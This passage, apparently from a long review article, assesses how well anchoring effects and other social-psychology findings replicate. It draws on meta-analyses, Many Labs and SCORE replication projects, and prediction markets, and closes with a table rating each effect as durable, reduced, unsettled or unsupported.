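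In Lieder's own experiments, which set the penalties for time and error separately, people adjusted less when the penalty for time was high and more when the penalty for error was high, whether or not they had come up with the anchor themselves. Röseler and colleagues object that the task was so unlike an ordinary anchoring experiment that the effect might not be anchoring. In ordinary experiments, prizes have mostly failed to reduce anchoring, and time limits have made no detectable difference. The theory also explains only why people stop adjusting early, not why they start from a number produced by a wheel of fortune, when someone trying to save time and effort would do better to start from their own guess.

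### Why the effect is easier to establish than its cause

Showing that anchoring exists takes one comparison, between people who saw a high number and people who saw a low one. If d is 0.8, roughly the average in the 2026 meta-analysis, about 50 people are enough for 80% power. A test of an explanation, like the test of the weather remark, usually looks for a change in the size of the effect. Detecting an increase from 0.8 to 1.0 takes about 3,100 people in four groups, and most experiments on the theories had between 30 and 600 participants. So it is unsurprising that the effect replicates while findings about what strengthens or weakens it appear in some studies and not in others.

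Testing who is most susceptible to anchoring is harder still. Theories that involve effort imply that some people, such as quick or careful thinkers, should resist anchors better. But in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues used more than 50,000 estimates to show that a person's score on one set of questions barely predicts their score on another. In the city study, the average correlation between people's adjustments on any two questions was 0.1. At that correlation, a score based on three questions has a reliability of only 0.25. A true correlation of 0.5 between quick thinking and resistance to anchors would then appear as 0.25 at most, and researchers would need about four times as many people to detect it.

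Anchoring may also have no single cause. A person judging a house's value may take the listing price as evidence, while the same person guessing a giraffe's weight after a raccoon's may be using the response scale differently. If so, every theory will succeed in some experiments and fail in others, and a failure shows only that the process that theory proposes is not necessary for that kind of anchoring.

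*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* calls for better tests of theory, and the project behind it includes an example. Across the published literature, effects were smaller in studies that paid people for accuracy, but those studies may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as their questions. The researchers varied payment directly in a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people. According to *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the paper, payment did not reduce the effect in that experiment.

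That experiment favoured adjustment and the view that an anchor has more effect when a person's own idea of the answer is vaguer and more variable. It fitted selective accessibility less well. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* recommends that future research concentrate on how informative and how extreme the anchor is, since these two features changed the effect most. Varying how informative the anchor is separates the explanations well, because an uninformative number should have no effect on someone who is only looking for a hint, but can still be a starting point for someone who adjusts.

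## 1996 to 2026: which kinds of anchoring hold up

Psychologists use the word "anchoring" for experiments that share little more than a number and an estimate. The number may refer to the quantity people are estimating, or it may appear in a product name, come from a dice roll or flash on a screen too quickly to notice. The effect replicates very reliably when the number refers to the quantity being estimated. The evidence is weaker the less the number has to do with the question.

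### Four questions in 36 samples

The biggest test is the first Many Labs project, in which Klein and colleagues reused four questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman's 1995 study. Each effect was significant in all 36 samples. Even the smallest, a d of 1.17, was larger than the 0.93 they calculated for the original study.

| Question | Low hint | Average estimate | High hint | Average estimate | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
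| Babies born per day in the US | more than 100 | 3,200 | fewer than 50,000 | 26,700 | 2.42 |
| Height of Mount Everest (feet) | more than 2,000 | 11,800 | less than 45,500 | 34,500 | 2.23 |
| Population of Chicago | more than 200,000 | 1.03 million | less than 5 million | 3.00 million | 1.79 |
| San Francisco to New York (miles) | more than 1,500 | 2,850 | less than 6,000 | 3,990 | 1.17 |

The comparison with 1995 is misleading because the original figure averages 15 questions from a different design. In ordinary units, the effects shrank. The median estimates of Everest's height in 1995 were 8,000 and 42,550 feet, a gap of about 34,500 feet, while the gap between the Many Labs averages was about 22,700 feet.

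The wording matters more than the size of the effect. Jacowitz and Kahneman asked people whether Everest was higher or lower than 2,000 feet. Klein and colleagues dropped that question and told participants, truthfully, either that the mountain is more than 2,000 feet high or that it is less than 45,500. The number was therefore a hint from someone who knew the answer, and it was reasonable for participants to use it.

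Taken literally, though, these hints should have had the opposite effect. "More than 2,000 feet" rules out only very low answers, so it should raise estimates if it changes them at all. Only about 15% of unaided guesses in 1995 were below the low number and 15% above the high one, so if people had simply discarded the excluded answers, the median guess would have risen slightly after the low number and fallen slightly after the high one.

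Participants evidently read more into the hint than it stated. Hardly anyone trying to be helpful would describe a 29,000-foot mountain as more than 2,000 feet high, so a trusting reader would reasonably but wrongly expect a height not far above 2,000 feet. These results show that people follow a number from someone who seems to know the answer, but they are poor evidence that an irrelevant number distorts judgement. The direction of the effect may also depend on the format, since the same kind of true hint pushed estimates the other way in the experiment on distances between cities.

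The usual comparison question has also held up in replications, though in smaller studies. In *Replicating Epley and Gilovich*, Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments with 653 people and found robust anchoring, both for numbers the experimenters supplied and for numbers people came up with themselves. How much people enjoy thinking made no detectable difference to either kind of anchoring.

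Some researchers used the selective accessibility theory to predict that mental exhaustion would strengthen anchoring, and others used it to predict that exhaustion would weaken anchoring. An experiment whose plan reviewers had approved in advance found no effect either way.

### What the average of 0.8 covers

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* includes 1,280 comparisons between a high anchor and a low one. The average effect is g = 0.825, with a 95% interval from 0.765 to 0.884. The effect remains large after correction for publication bias, and *50 Years of Anchoring*, the earlier version of the paper, describes the reduction as small. Such corrections can fail, as the priming literature showed, but preregistered experiments on anchoring have also found large effects, whereas those on priming mostly found no effect.

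The average effect of 0.825 is a poor guide to any particular experiment. I² is 93.7%, so chance accounts for only about 6% of the variation between results. If a typical comparison involved 200 people, the standard deviation of the true effects would be about 0.57. If those effects also followed a bell curve around the average, about one in 14 would be zero or negative.

Part of this variation depends on the kind of number. Effects were smaller or absent for random numbers, for numbers that people merely saw, and for numbers from a different dimension, such as a height that people consider before estimating a width. The preregistered experiment with 1,968 people confirmed that numbers from a different dimension have less effect.

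Studies that told people which way to adjust had tended to find smaller anchoring effects, but this information made little or no difference in the experiment reported in *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*. It also mattered little whether the anchor was a precise or a round number, or whether a page break separated it from the estimate.

### Numbers that people merely see

In 1996 Wilson and colleagues reported an anchoring effect in students who had copied out pages of numbers. Researchers call this "basic" anchoring to distinguish it from anchoring produced by the standard method, which uses a comparison question. Noel Brewer and Gretchen Chapman called the basic effect fragile in the title of their 2002 article.

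In *Incidental environmental anchors*, Critcher and Gilovich (2008) made the bolder claim that a number could influence judgements just by being in the surroundings. They reported that people expected more from an athlete with a high number on his jersey, and were willing to pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17.

In the experiment that others later repeated, 207 people read about a new mobile phone called either the P97 or the P17 and estimated what share of its sales would be in the United States. The average estimate was 58.1% for the P97 and 51.9% for the P17 (d = 0.30, 95% interval 0.02 to 0.58). Even at face value this effect is small. The numbers in the names differed by 80 and the average estimates by 6.2 percentage points, which gives an anchoring index of 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the wheel of fortune. With 207 people, an effect smaller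 than about d = 0.27 would not have reached significance, and so could not have been reported as a success.

Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in Many Labs 2 with 6,826 people. The average estimated share of sales was 49.9% for the P97 and 49.0% for the P17, a d of 0.04 with an interval from −0.01 to 0.09. The upper limit corresponds to about two percentage points, so any effect of the name is too small to matter much to a manufacturer.

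Critcher and Gilovich had used paper questionnaires in case the number keys on a keyboard acted as anchors. Klein and colleagues therefore used paper at 11 sites, with 1,112 people. At these sites, the P97 group gave slightly lower estimates than the P17 group (d = −0.01, interval −0.13 to 0.10). This rules out the original effect under the conditions Critcher and Gilovich had chosen.

In *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers’ Price Estimations?* (2020), David Shanks and colleagues applied the same method to prices in three studies and found no significant effect of incidental numbers. They did find robust effects with standard anchoring questions, so careless participants or poorly chosen questions are unlikely to explain the failure. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors* lists these two replication projects, both as failures.

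Shanks and colleagues concluded that anchoring requires people to think explicitly about the number. The Everest question fits this conclusion even though it included no comparison, because nobody can use a hint about a mountain's height without thinking about the height. People can copy a page of numbers or read a phone's name without connecting the number with the estimate.

Mussweiler and Englich's 2005 study of car prices suggested that numbers people cannot consciously see can still influence their judgements. In 2021 a German team published two close, preregistered replications with large samples, and neither found the effect. The original finding had seemed plausible partly because the selective accessibility theory treats anchoring as a form of priming. But the theory also requires people to compare the number with what they are judging. They cannot do this deliberately if they have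 not noticed the number, so it should have no effect.

### What people will pay

The 2003 experiment with social security numbers also differed, because the students considered the number as a price. Later attempts to influence prices with an arbitrary number have had mixed results.

Oscar Bergman and colleagues got similar results in Sweden in 2010 with a very similar design. In 2017, researchers at Nankai University in China asked students about prices equal to the last two digits of their phone numbers. Offers for chocolates seemed to rise with the digits, but offers for wine did not, and none of the relationships was significant. The relevant group had only 30 people. A study of that size would detect a true correlation of .33, the value found for the wines in 2003, only about 43% of the time, so its result means little.

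A 2012 study by the economists Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis is harder to dismiss. Their 79 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, saw two dice rolled to set the anchor, then named their selling price for each product. The dice had no effect, and a sample of that size would detect a correlation of .33 about 85% of the time.

Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, also used dice. They asked people whether they would sell a bottle of wine for a random price between €0 and €9.90, and later asked for the lowest price they would accept. The researchers had planned to test whether taking part in an auction would weaken anchoring, but they found no anchoring effect.

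In both failures, unlike in the 2003 experiment, the number came from dice that people could see, and people were selling rather than buying. Either difference could explain the failures, or the true effect could be smaller than it seemed. The dice are the more interesting explanation, because people might suspect that an experimenter who asks about their social security digits has a reason for asking.

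Chapman and Eric Johnson tested this suspicion in 1999 by asking participants what they thought of the number. About a third said it was informative. Among them, the correlation between number and price was about a quarter as strong as among everyone else, the opposite of what the suspicion predicts. This does not settle the matter, because people's accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable, as Nisbett and Wilson's students showed.

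Random numbers can still influence estimates of facts. The slot machine in Bahník's Prague experiment produced an anchoring index of about 0.23, which is lower than most of the classic results but well above zero. Someone who has no idea how long a pyramid's side is may have nothing better to start from than the number on the machine, whereas wine buyers have at least some idea of what a bottle is worth to them.

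The other experiment in the 2003 article, in which people named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise, also produced a much weaker effect when economists in Bologna repeated it with the original recording.

*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of what people would pay for something or accept to give it up. The average anchoring effect was moderate, and smaller than the early studies had suggested. The finding of an effect is more credible because Maniadis had taken part in two of the failed replications.

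Researchers disagree about what the effect depends on. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (2019) pooled earlier data with new replications and concluded that anchoring of prices holds up across procedures, populations and settings. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* reached the conclusion in its title. If that were generally true, the 2003 experiment should have found no effect, since its students spent real money. The best guess is that an arbitrary price shifts valuations modestly on average, but nobody can yet reliably predict when it will. A shop should expect a far smaller increase than the one Ariely and colleagues reported.

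### Damages and prison sentences

Demands for damages or prison terms are rarely arbitrary, so legal studies are better suited to finding strong anchoring than irrational anchoring. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 93 effects from 29 studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of whom were legal professionals or law students.

| Comparison | Effects | Average d (95% interval) | After correction for publication bias |
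|---|---|---|---|
| An anchor against no anchor | 56 | 0.58 (0.44 to 0.73) | 0.40 |
| A high anchor against a low one | 37 | 0.91 (0.69 to 1.12) | 0.62 |

Bystranowski and colleagues suggest that the effect is smaller when the comparison is with a control group because people who see no anchor supply their own, which makes their answers more varied. A simpler explanation is that a high anchor pulls estimates up and a low one pulls them down, so comparing the two measures both shifts.

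The correction assumes that, without publication bias, small studies would scatter evenly above and below the average. It fills the gap on the low side with 14 imaginary studies for each type of comparison. The method performs poorly when true effects vary as much as these do, so 0.40 and 0.62 are only rough figures, though both are still substantial effects.

Plaintiffs' demands had some of the largest effects, averaging d = 0.82 against a control group. A demand could reasonably influence a juror, since people who have suffered more tend to ask for more. In a 1996 experiment, Chapman and Brian Bornstein found that larger demands increased awards but did not change how badly people thought the plaintiff was hurt. This suggests people did not treat the demand as evidence of injury, but the comparisons between high and low demands involved 14 people or fewer.

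Statutory limits on damages also seemed to act as anchors (d = 0.99, from only five effects). A limit well above what jurors had in mind could therefore raise some awards, although legislators intend it to limit them.

In the meta-analysis, the average d against a control group was 0.52 for numbers that Bystranowski and colleagues classed as irrelevant and 0.59 for relevant ones. This need not contradict the finding that irrelevant numbers have less effect, because the irrelevant category is broad. It includes evidence that a court has ruled inadmissible, sentences suggested by a journalist and awards on a television court show. A judge is supposed to ignore all of these, but unlike the number on a phone, each reflects someone's view of a proper sentence or award.

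Truly meaningless anchors, such as the cost of renovating a courtroom, are rare in this research. Valerie Reyna and colleagues compared meaningful and meaningless anchors in 2015 and found a gap between high and low anchors of 0.93 for the meaningful ones and 0.54 for the meaningless ones. Each figure comes from 44 people, and the interval for the meaningless anchors includes zero.

Estimates from the experiments with random sentencing demands are no more precise. Bystranowski and colleagues estimate the three effects in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* at 0.83, 0.71 and 0.80, based on 42, 39 and 52 participants. Each 95% interval runs from less than 0.2 to about 1.4 or 1.5. No study in the collection that compared high with low anchors had more than 173 participants. The dice result, which popular accounts present as a scandal about judges, therefore needs a large replication, this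 time with experienced judges.

Anchors affected professionals slightly less than laypeople. The average effect was 0.49 for professionals and 0.64 for laypeople when compared with a control group, and 0.84 and 0.94 when high anchors were compared with low ones. Neither difference was significant. Few studies tested both groups on the same case, so the gap could also reflect differences between the cases.

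The evidence is mixed on whether a defendant's lawyer can weaken the effect of an inflated demand by naming a lower figure. In comparisons with a control group, the main anchor had an average effect of 0.63 when it was the only prominent number and 0.40 when another party had countered it. In comparisons between high and low anchors, the pattern reversed, with an average effect of 0.84 for a single number and 1.18 with a counter-offer.

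Anchors have a stronger effect in bargaining outside court. Dan Orr and Chris Guthrie's 2006 meta-analysis of simulated negotiations, cited by Bystranowski and colleagues, found an average correlation of .5 between the anchor and the outcome, equivalent to a d of about 1.15. Here too the anchor is informative, because an opening offer indicates what the other side hopes to get.

### Looking for people who anchor easily

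Published studies have linked susceptibility to anchoring with narcissism, autistic tendencies, openness to experience and intelligence. Most of these links have not held up, and meta-analyses have found average correlations of about zero with the main personality traits, cognitive ability and self-control.

To study such links, researchers need a score for each person. One common score is

(estimate − anchor) ÷ (true value − anchor).

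A person who repeats the anchor scores 0 and a person who gives the right answer scores 1. For example, the Rio Grande is 1,885 miles long, so someone who considers an anchor of 5,000 miles and then guesses 3,000 has moved 2,000 of the 3,115 miles towards the truth and scores 0.64.

A useful score of susceptibility to anchoring should be consistent across questions, so that a person who stays close to the anchor on a question about rivers also does so on one about the speed of house cats. Röseler and colleagues calculated four versions of the score, where the data allowed, for 41 studies with 9,825 participants. The average correlation between a person's scores on any two questions was about .13. At that correlation, a typical study's six questions give a reliability of about .46, and researchers would need about 17 questions to reach the conventional minimum of .7.

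Low reliability is compatible with a strong average effect, because reliability depends on how much people differ from one another. If a high number shifted everyone's estimate by the same amount, the effect would be easy to detect, but the differences between people's scores would be only noise.

A few studies produced consistent scores, but Röseler and colleagues doubt that those scores measured anchoring. If a study uses only high anchors, anyone who tends to guess high will give answers close to them, whether or not the anchors had any influence. The most consistent scores, with an average correlation of .93, came from a study in which people priced three hotels at once after seeing a single number, and similar answers to such similar questions are unsurprising.

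Other researchers have found consistent differences between people by asking them for an estimate, showing them someone else's and letting them revise their own. Röseler and colleagues argue that this procedure measures how much weight a person gives to advice, which is a different trait from susceptibility to anchoring.

The scores are so unreliable that the null results do not prove everyone is equally susceptible, but they do mean that no questionnaire can currently identify judges or negotiators who are prone to anchoring. Knowledge of the subject is a better predictor. In the experiment with 1,968 people, those who felt they knew more about a topic shifted less. The same person may know a lot about rivers and nothing about cats, which would help to explain why scores on one question predict scores on the next so poorly.

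## 2015 to 2026: telling durable effects from fragile ones

Two effects that look equally well supported when published can hold up very differently in replications. People's estimates still move toward a number in a comparison question, but a number in a phone's name barely affects their estimates. Few published findings get a test as large as Many Labs, so readers have to judge the rest by other means. Since 2015 researchers have measured how often findings replicate, and how well meta-analyses, forecasts and warning signs predict which ones will.

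### How often findings replicate

Someone who knows nothing else about a psychology finding should start from the base rate of replication in the field, which the Reproducibility Project estimated by repeating 100 studies. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported that 36% of the originally significant results were significant again, and that the average correlation fell from .40 to .20. Cognitive findings replicated twice as often as social ones (21 of 42, or 50%, against 14 of 55, or 25%). Inbar gives slightly higher figures, 53% and 28%, which match the replicating teams' own judgements of whether they had succeeded.

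The social findings had also started out weaker. In the project's social psychology journal the average correlation fell from .29 to .07, and in its cognitive journal from .47 to .27, although the cognitive studies typically had about half as many participants. An index of each finding's importance, based partly on how often other researchers had cited it, had almost no relationship with replication success (−.11).

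SCORE, a programme funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, covered the social sciences more widely. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. They got a significant result in the original direction for 55% of the claims, or 49% when every paper counts equally. The median correlation fell from .25 in the original studies to .10 in the replications. The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting the published effect, so low power explains few of the failures.

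For psychology alone the figure was also 49%. This is weak evidence of improvement on 36%, because it rests on 58 papers (95% interval about 36% to 62%) and they came from 13 journals instead of three. Both projects also lean toward studies that are cheap to repeat.

In about 10% of the SCORE papers, the new result was significant in the opposite direction. If every failed finding were a false positive, chance would produce such a reversal in at most 2.5% of papers, so some effects seem to reverse with different people, data or methods. This gives slightly stronger evidence than the Many Labs projects did that context explains some failed replications, although many SCORE teams used existing datasets and departed further from the original procedure.

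### What counts as a replication

Tyner and colleagues judged the same replications by 13 definitions of success, and the share that passed ranged from 29% to 75%. The definitions test for different things. The last column below applies six of them to a pair of studies with the project's median figures, an original with 206 people and a correlation of .25 and a replication with 545 people and a correlation of .10.

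| Question | Papers that passed | Typical pair |
|---|---|---|
| Do the two studies, pooled, show a significant effect? | 75% | passes |
| Is the new effect large enough that the original study could have had a one-in-three chance of detecting it? | 69% | passes |
| Does the new estimate fall within the range that the original predicts for a replication of this size? | 51% | just passes (.10, range .09 to .39) |
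| Is the new effect significant in the same direction? | 49% | passes |
| Does the new estimate lie inside the original's 95% interval? | 39% | fails (.10, interval .12 to .37) |
| Does the original estimate lie inside the replication's 95% interval? | 29% | fails (.25, interval .02 to .18) |

A typical replication confirms that some effect exists but contradicts its published size. Pooling the original and replication data is the most lenient test because it includes the original study, which researchers selected for being significant. Pooling makes sense only if journals did not filter the original results, and for most of these effects they did.

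Some definitions of replication give absurd results. If the new estimate only has to lie inside the original interval, flag priming replicated, because the original interval ran from d = 0.01 to 0.99 and Many Labs found 0.03. If the original estimate has to lie inside the new interval, anchoring failed, because every anchoring effect in Many Labs was larger than the original. It is more useful to ask how big the effect was in the best test, and how big it could still be.

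### Meta-analysis against replication

*Comparing Meta-Analyses and Pre-Registered Multiple Labs Replication Projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2020) examined 15 effects in psychology that had both a meta-analysis and a single replication by many laboratories. The two estimates differed significantly for 12 of the effects, and the meta-analytic estimate was on average almost three times as large. Three methods of correcting for publication bias did little to close the gap.

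Incidental anchoring was one of the 15. The replication gave d = 0.04 and the meta-analysis gave 0.40 even after correction. Ulrich Schimmack suspected that the meta-analysis, whose data came from an unpublished thesis, had recorded the wrong results from some of the studies. An article often reports several tests, but its publication usually depends on one of them. If a meta-analyst records one of the others, the pattern that the correction methods look for disappears. In a post on Replication Index, Schimmack recoded the studies by their central test and found that

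predicted correlation = 0.039 + 1.68 × standard error.

By this formula, a study of 100 people would find a correlation of about .21, a study of 1,000 people about .09, and an ideally large study about .04. Of the published tests, 73% were significant, but the strength of the results suggested that only about 6% of all the tests researchers ran would have been significant.

The corrected correlation of .04 matches the replication much better, but it is weaker support for bias correction than it seems. Schimmack already knew the replication's result when choosing how to recode the studies, so the choice had some of the flexibility that inflates ordinary findings. The correlation's interval also reaches about .15, a d of 0.3, while the Many Labs 2 interval stopped at 0.09.

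Correction can therefore show that a literature is inflated, but it rarely shows by how much. Different corrections to the behavioural priming literature, for example, gave estimates from 0.03 to 0.29. Other researchers who reanalysed the 15 pairs still concluded that the meta-analyses carry information about how the replications turned out. The averages for anchoring (0.83) and behavioural priming (0.37) at least put the two in the right order.

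### Can anyone tell in advance?

Researchers have also tried to predict which findings will replicate by pooling their own forecasts. In a prediction market, participants trade contracts that pay out only if a study replicates, so a contract's price reflects the group's estimate of the probability that it will. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) gave each participant $50 to trade on whether classic findings in social psychology and decision-making would replicate. A team based at the University of Hong Kong then repeated the studies with samples large enough for 95% power.

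Market prices implied an average 70% chance of success, but 16 of the 28 findings (57%) replicated. The price was on the right side of 50% for 18 findings, two more than if someone had predicted success every time. The correlation between price and outcome was .43, with an interval from .07 to .69. Earlier markets did better. In data that Gordon and others pooled in 2021, the price was on the right side 73% of the time and the correlation was .58, but the traders were again too optimistic, by 14 percentage points.

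SCORE used a prediction market and structured group discussions to forecast whether findings from 3,000 papers would replicate. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, checked the forecasts against 37 replications. Both methods had an AUC of 0.76, meaning they would rank a finding that replicated above one that did not 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The market classified 73% of the findings correctly and the discussion groups 68%. Zimmer (2026) reports in the New York Times that experts in the programme were right about three quarters of the time across 132 replications.

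Machines have been less consistent at predicting replication. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019) describes a statistical model that was trained on part of the data from four replication projects and classified 70% of the findings in the rest correctly, with an AUC of 0.77. But Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that none of SCORE's three automated systems could separate findings that replicated from those that did not. The systems learned to imitate experts' assessments, so they were unlikely to do better than the experts. The 2019 model may also have had an easier task, since it could improve its predictions a lot by learning which fields and journals tend to produce findings that fail to replicate, and SCORE's papers were more varied.

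The latest results come from a public contest in which the Center for Open Science, an American nonprofit that coordinated much of SCORE, scored teams by the average squared gap between their forecasts and the outcomes (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50% every time gives a score of 0.25.

| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate, top-rated fifth | Replication rate, bottom-rated fifth |
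|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points above the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

The teams could train on the first round's outcomes before the second, which probably explains the jump. Forecasts were worse in the third round, which used claims from a different project on health behaviour, so part of what the models had learned may apply only to SCORE. The figures also overstate the teams' performance, because each counts only its best-scoring model. The Center for Open Science wants scores consistently below 0.20 before anyone relies on such systems.

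Researchers seem to disagree about prediction, with some saying that experts can predict which findings will replicate and others that prediction is unreliable and there are no shortcuts. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* gives a median correlation of only .23 between forecasts and outcomes in SCORE. Other signs of credibility were even more weakly related to whether a finding held up under replication or reanalysis, with a median correlation of .08 in either direction.

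The reports are compatible because forecasts can be better than chance and still often be wrong. Suppose that half of 100 findings are replicable and forecasters classify 73% of each half correctly. Of the 50 findings they predict will fail, 13 or 14 would have replicated. That is accurate enough for a funder deciding which 20 findings to retest first, but not for a reader who wants to know about one particular finding. Forecasts also seem to be less accurate for a set of well-known experiments from one field, where forecasters can't benefit from knowing that findings in some fields replicate more often than in others.

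### Warning signs

Readers who distrust a finding usually point to some feature of the study. Researchers have tested some of these warning signs against replication results, while others are only plausible.

An original p value just under .05 is the best-supported sign that an effect is fragile. In the pooled prediction-market data, 74% of findings with an original p below .005 replicated, compared with 28% of those between .005 and .05. In the Reproducibility Project, the correlation between the original p value and replication success was −.33. The replications generally had enough power to detect the published effects, so bad luck can't account for a 28% success rate. Many of the original effects must have been inflated or absent.

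A small sample alone is a poor sign that a finding will fail to replicate. In the Reproducibility Project, studies with larger samples replicated slightly less often (a correlation of −.15). Sample size depends partly on the kind of study, since cognitive psychologists test a few people on hundreds of trials, and researchers who expect a small effect recruit more people. Mac Giolla and colleagues found that social priming studies that later replicated had a median of 60 participants, compared with about 46 for the rest, but the difference was not significant. There is more reason to distrust a small between-subjects experiment with a p value near .05, such as the hot coffee study, where p was exactly .05.

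An effect that seems too large for its cause is a plausible sign of fragility, with some indirect support. Examples are the findings that rain lowers life satisfaction by more than widowhood does and that hunger affects judges with a d of 2. None of the large replication projects measured this mismatch directly. The closest measure is how surprising raters found each result, which had a correlation of −.24 with replication success. Large effects generally replicate better than small ones, however. The correlation between original effect size and replication success was .30 in the Reproducibility Project, and some of the anchoring effects that hold up best have a d of 2 or more.

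**A long gap between the cue and the judgement.** This is only a plausible sign that an effect is fragile. Semantic priming works over a fraction of a second and replicates, while primes that were supposed to last through a questionnaire or a walk down a corridor have failed to replicate. But the two kinds of experiment also differ in their designs and outcomes, and none of the projects tested the gap itself. Anchoring is a counterexample, since Bahník's numbers still had an effect after 12 intervening questions. The sign probably applies to ideas that come to mind fleetingly, not to numbers that people have stopped to think about.

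**Outcomes scored by someone who knows the condition.** The second Brussels walking experiment, though small, suggests that experimenters' expectations can produce an effect. Neither the Open Science Collaboration nor Mac Giolla's team analysed blinding as a predictor of replication. Replicators who introduce blinding usually also test more people and preregister, so a failed replication does not show which change was responsible. Poor blinding is a good reason to doubt a result, but there is no evidence of how well it predicts failure. Good blinding does not guarantee that an effect will replicate, since effects of primes shown on a computer screen have also failed to do so.

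**Support only from the originators.** Mac Giolla and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of successful replication in social priming was having an original researcher on the replication team. Every successful replication had one, and this factor accounted for about 98% of the variation between effect sizes beyond what chance would produce.

Only one of the 12 successes was preregistered, and their median sample was 60, compared with 132 for the replications that failed. When original researchers ran or designed large preregistered tests, as Caruso did for money and Dijksterhuis for professors, the effects disappeared. The warning sign is therefore that a finding's only support comes from small studies that were not preregistered and were run by the people who proposed it. Whether this sign is as useful outside social priming is unknown. Researchers' standing is a much weaker guide,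 since the original team's experience and expertise correlated at only −.07 with success in the Reproducibility Project.

### Looking up the record

Readers can check whether anyone has repeated the study before weighing signs like these. FORRT's online atlas lists replications by original article and labels each one failed, successful or mixed. Its entry for the hot-coffee article, *Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth*, records two replications, both failed.

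That is correct but easy to misread. One of the two replications repeated only the heat-pad experiment, so the coffee experiment has failed to replicate once, not twice. The label "failed" also doesn't show how large an effect the replication could have missed or which definition of success the replicators used. The atlas is a good way to find the studies, but it can't replace reading their intervals.

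### The effects compared

In the table below, "durable" means that large or repeated tests keep finding the effect. "Reduced" means that tests still find it, but in a much smaller or narrower form than the famous version. "Unsupported" means that the best tests found no meaningful effect. "Unsettled" means that nobody has run a good enough test or that the results conflict. Estimates come from the largest careful test where there is one, and otherwise from a meta-analysis or the original study.

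| Effect | Narrowest claim that survives | Best estimate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring by a number people consider | Estimates move toward the number | g = 0.83 (0.77 to 0.88) | durable |
| Anchoring by a random number | Works for unfamiliar facts, less strongly | anchoring index about 0.23 | reduced |
| Arbitrary numbers and prices | A modest average shift, hard to predict | smaller than in 2003 | reduced |
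| Demands and legal awards | Higher demands bring higher awards and sentences | d = 0.91, or 0.62 after correction | durable |
| Dice and prison sentences | Found in three small experiments | d about 0.8, very imprecise | unsettled |
| Numbers merely seen, or flashed too fast to see | None | d = 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.09) for a product name | unsupported |
| Famous name on a quotation | People agree more with a sentence from someone they admire | d = 0.32 | durable |
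| "Warm" or "cold" in a description | The word changes the overall impression | d about 0.66 | durable |
| Good looks and character | Attractive faces get better ratings on other traits | r = .20 to .39 | durable |
| Good looks and essay marks | Found in one small experiment | 2.5 points out of 9 for a poor essay | unsettled |
| A teacher's manner and his looks or accent | Found in one experiment | d = 0.70 to 0.87 | unsettled |
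| Foreign accent and belief | Perhaps slightly less belief | 0.5 cm on a 14 cm line | unsettled |
| Weather and life satisfaction | Sunshine may have a trace of an effect | close to zero | reduced |
| Induced mood and life satisfaction | Perhaps a weak effect | small and inconsistent | unsettled |
| Fear, anger and perceived risk | Habitual fear and anger may go with different views of risk | mixed | unsettled |
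| Film clips and financial risk-taking | None | no detectable effect in 7,000 people | unsupported |
| Sadness and prices | Sad people may pay more for new things | d = 0.43 (0.12 to 0.77) | unsettled |
| Disgust and unethical behaviour | None | no effect in 1,239 people | unsupported |
| Meal breaks and parole | Refusals rise before breaks, partly because of case order | no sound estimate for hunger | unsettled |
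| Semantic priming | Related words speed recognition | 17 people are enough to detect it | durable |
| Hostile words and impressions | None | d = 0.09 (−0.04 to 0.22) | unsupported |
| Old-age words and walking speed | None | d about −0.07 | unsupported |
| Action words and activity | At most a weak effect | r = .09 and −.07 | unsettled |
| Professors and trivia scores | None | 0.14 percentage points (−0.71 to 1.00) | unsupported |
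| Flags and conservative opinions | None | d = 0.03 | unsupported |
| Banknotes and support for the system | None | d = −0.02 | unsupported |
| Money and helpfulness | Found mainly in studies without preregistration | no reliable estimate | unsettled |
| Warm objects and kindness | None | r = −.03 and .02 | unsupported |
| Heavy clipboards and importance | None | d = 0.03 | unsupported |
| A book's weight and its importance | May matter while people hold the book | d = 0.64 in one study | unsettled |
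| Cleanliness and moral leniency | None | d about 0.01 | unsupported |
| Disgust and moral severity | None | d = 0.11, gone after correction | unsupported |
| Pen in the teeth and cartoons | None | 0.03 points out of 9 (−0.11 to 0.16) | unsupported |
| Posed smiles and happiness | People who smile on purpose report feeling slightly happier | d about 0.2 | reduced |
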